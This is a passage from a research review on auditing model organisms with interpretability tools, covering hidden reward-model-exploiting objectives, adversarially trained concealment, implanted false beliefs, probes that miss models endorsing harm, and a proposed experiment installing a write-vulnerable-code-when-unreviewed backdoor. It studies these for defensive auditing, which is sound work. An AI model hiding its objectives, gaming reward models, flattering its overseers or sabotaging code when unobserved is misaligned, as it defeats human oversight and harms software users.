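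The SAE, logit lens and oracles also read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which might not evoke a behavior that depends on context. For example, none of the white-box tools helped the agent discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The tools helped more with document-trained models that opposed AI regulation. When these models had the milder training against confession, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using the SAE and 14 using activation oracles.

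A failed audit therefore doesn't show that a behavior is diffuse or entangled, because the tool may have been used on the wrong prompts or the agent may have misunderstood a clear result. A successful audit doesn't show that the behavior is compact either, since the best method didn't look at activations. The models also differ in how strongly they show their behavior, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that AuditBench doesn't explicitly control for this.

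### An audit of a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four human teams audit a model without telling them its objective. The model exploited flaws in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training, and hid this. Three of the teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

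The audit teams had several methods, including an SAE, which they used to inspect which features were active. Another method had the model write the user's next message, which can reveal information the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant. Because the teams had several methods, we can't infer from their success how much the SAE contributed on its own.

A public replication of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, was trained in three stages. The first stage used synthetic documents about the biases of reward models. The second used pairs of better and worse answers to train the model to exploit those biases. The third used adversarial training to make it resist questions about its objective.

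In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, independent researcher James Hoffend compared the model's features after each training stage. He used 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. He ran these answers through all three versions of the model and, for each SAE feature, subtracted the average activation on the confessions from the average on the concealing answers.

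| Feature | After documents | After training to exploit | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with praise | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflecting with stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

The two deflection features distinguish concealment from confession only after adversarial training. If this result holds up, an auditor who found them in the finished model would be seeing an effect of the training against confession, and might learn little about how the model represents its objective. But after training on the documents, feature 33404 was already much more active on answers that conceal than on answers that confess, so adversarial training didn't create every sign of concealment.

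This is one researcher's analysis of a few features in one model, posted on a forum. Hoffend averaged the activations over each answer before applying the SAE, which may have blurred the features, and he didn't steer the model with them. The deflection features may represent a writing style, such as opening with a compliment, that the model happened to learn in the last stage.

### Quirks of equal strength

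Szablewski and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all versions showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference version's.

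Researchers trained finished models on documents, on demonstrations, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They applied each method with and without unrelated data, producing six versions. For a seventh, "integrated" version, they changed part of the preference data that OLMo's developers had used to make the model an assistant, then repeated that stage of training. This is closer to how a model might acquire an unintended preference, because the relevant examples are part of a much broader dataset.

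Even when the quirks were equally strong, the training method greatly affected how well four white-box tools revealed them. The methods that made a quirk easiest and hardest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The integrated version was often among the hardest to find, which supports the idea that narrow training makes a behavior unusually easy to find.

Narrow training doesn't guarantee a readable trace, however. The team also trained 96 "student" models on conversations written by models that already had a quirk. This training was also narrow and came after a model was finished, but the tools generally revealed much less about the students than about the original models.

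These tests mostly used activations from text unrelated to the quirk, so they could miss a preference for Italian food that is prominent only when someone asks for a dinner recipe, as Minder and colleagues' method could.

A tool can also fail because training has damaged the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 of the OLMo models. The logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores and 0.61 with scores on a test of conversational ability.

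A similar pattern appeared in 80 models with hidden rules for yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Retraining these models with DPO restored abilities that their original training had harmed. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to have rules that became easier to recover with the logit lens. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them. But they mean that when auditors can't read a behavior, it could be well integrated into a capable model or hidden in one damaged by its training, and auditors can't tell which from audit scores.

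Training can also leave internal differences that don't affect how well a probe works. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of small networks in which the two networks had different early training but the same final training. In most pairs, the two networks came to behave alike, but their representations still differed. In a longer test, the difference persisted through 50,000 updates on the shared data. Linear probes seemed to work about equally well on both networks in a pair when there was plenty of data.

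### Implanted beliefs

Implanted false facts are the best parallel for an implanted state that becomes integrated, because researchers can compare them with facts the model learned in ordinary training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights with a tool called AlphaEdit, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same amount of web text. The facts ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

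Training on documents implanted false facts more effectively than prompting or AlphaEdit. One set of documents said that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the researchers tested whether the trained model used this when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Document-trained models generally applied their false facts in such tasks. They also kept most of their false beliefs when told that they had just been finetuned on something false and when another model argued against those beliefs, although they gave up obvious falsehoods more easily. Prompted models also applied the false facts but often abandoned them under pressure, and AlphaEdit rarely produced a coherent belief.

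The team then fitted linear probes to true and false statements about general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. Whether the facts were implanted with prompts or documents, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. A truth probe can therefore give much the same result for a belief the model abandons under pressure as for one it keeps.

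In a harder test, researchers looked for any shared difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the falsehoods implanted through documents, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

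A probe fitted on other topics can therefore struggle to distinguish implanted information from genuine knowledge, though a direction specific to one false fact might still exist. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact. The researchers used an SAE to interpret one probe and found that it relied partly on features for how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected the style of the training data.

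Another experiment bears on how a belief becomes integrated. The team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks. Models that give the same answer to a direct question can therefore differ in how widely the fact affects their behavior. Measuring salience and entanglement in these models would show whether the internal representation changes too.

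The other experiment used LoRA with a rank of 1, which restricts the change in each adapted weight matrix to a single direction. This worked poorly after one pass through the documents but implanted strong beliefs after ten. A belief that affects many answers can therefore come from a simple change to each matrix, though many matrices may change.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine training on documents with prompting in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, putting a tag with the relevant fact before each document. They then put a new false fact in the tag. The model acted on the new fact without citing the tag 9% of the time before training, 65% after training with 100 facts, and 86% after training with 10,000.

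One experiment used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations while it answered. This count, the falsity signal, was high when the original model was given a false fact in the tag. A model trained on documents about one false fact produced little signal for that fact but still flagged other falsehoods. The model trained with tags produced little signal for new false facts in the tag. Yet it gave up those facts under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact gave up theirs. A weak falsity signal is therefore not enough to show that a belief is robust.

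Some evidence suggests that the training also weakened the signal more generally. When the team put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the trained models produced a weaker signal than the original model. In another experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the measured belief rate on several tests, but the model may only have learned to stop citing the tag.

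A factual belief is also simpler to implant than a goal. A language model already has ways to store and use facts, so it can handle a plausible new one the same way. A goal has to influence which action the model chooses, and it may conflict with goals from earlier training. Slocum and colleagues list implanting values as an open problem.

### Models that endorse their behavior

If training successfully implants a false belief, a probe for lying has nothing to detect when the model states that belief. A model that represents 450°F as the right temperature, for example, isn't lying when it recommends it. Similarly, a probe for conflict between a model's actions and its values won't detect a harmful act that the model endorses. A coding model might insert a vulnerability because it represents doing so as a way to protect the public from the software's owner.

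*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026), a preliminary single-author preprint, reports that probes can miss this kind of misbehavior.

The problem affects only probes that depend on such a conflict. It's unclear whether Anthropic's defection probe does, since even one of its random directions worked well. And if a model endorses a harmful act but hides it from overseers, its activations must still differ when nobody is watching. A model that doesn't try to hide the act is easier to catch with ordinary tests, unless the act is so rare that testers never create the right situation. Then searching for conflict or concealment wouldn't help, and a monitor would have to recognize the harmful act itself.

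### A controlled experiment

The comparison that would test the artifact explanation could also measure spread and entanglement, which no published study has done for a single behavior installed in several ways. One suitable behavior would be writing vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that nobody will review it. Researchers could start from a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and install the behavior by five routes:

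1. **Matched pairs:** examples that differ only in one fixed sentence about review, with secure code in one and vulnerable code in the other.
2. **Varied demonstrations:** examples with many different cues and kinds of vulnerability.
3. **Documents:** texts that describe a model with this behavior.
4. **Integrated data:** the varied demonstrations, spread through the data from the model's original training as an assistant.
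5. **Reinforcement learning:** no examples of the behavior, but a grader that rewards short, working code and penalizes vulnerabilities only when the prompt mentions a review.

The fixed sentence from the first route would be among the cues in all the other routes, so that researchers could give every model the same test. They would adjust the amount of training until the models misbehaved equally often on new prompts containing that sentence, and would exclude models whose general abilities had declined. They would repeat each route with several random seeds. As a control, they would train versions that add harmless comments instead of vulnerabilities.

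The measurements would use prompts that cause the behavior and similar prompts that don't. The last column gives the results to expect if deliberate implantation is what makes a behavior easy to find and remove.

| Property | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Ratio of between-class to within-class variance at each layer | Highest for matched pairs, lowest for reinforcement learning |
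| Spread | Number of directions to delete before probes fail, and number of heads and MLPs that carry most of the effect | Lowest for matched pairs, highest for reinforcement learning |
| Damage on removal | Loss of coding and general ability, beyond the loss from an equally strong unrelated edit | Least for matched pairs, most for reinforcement learning |

If all five routes gave similar results, the clarity would more likely come from the behavior or from the model's existing representations. A signal could also have some of the three properties without the others. For example, reinforcement learning might produce one that is linearly decodable but not salient. Researchers would have to run the same test on the original model, because it probably represents whether someone will review the code even though it doesn't misbehave.

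The reinforcement learning route would be the hardest to carry out because the model might never discover the behavior, or might find a different way to earn the reward. Giving it hints or documents about the exploit would help, but would also make the method more like planting the behavior directly. Even if the model discovered the behavior unaided, researchers would have chosen the flawed grader deliberately, so the model would be only a partial substitute for one whose developers had used a flawed grader by mistake.

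An easier version could start with the quirk models that Szablewski and colleagues released, since these already show each quirk about equally often. Researchers could measure all three properties on prompts that evoke the quirk, which the original tests mostly avoided. They would need to subtract the same measurements taken on the original models, because any language model's activations differ between a conversation about food and one about something else.
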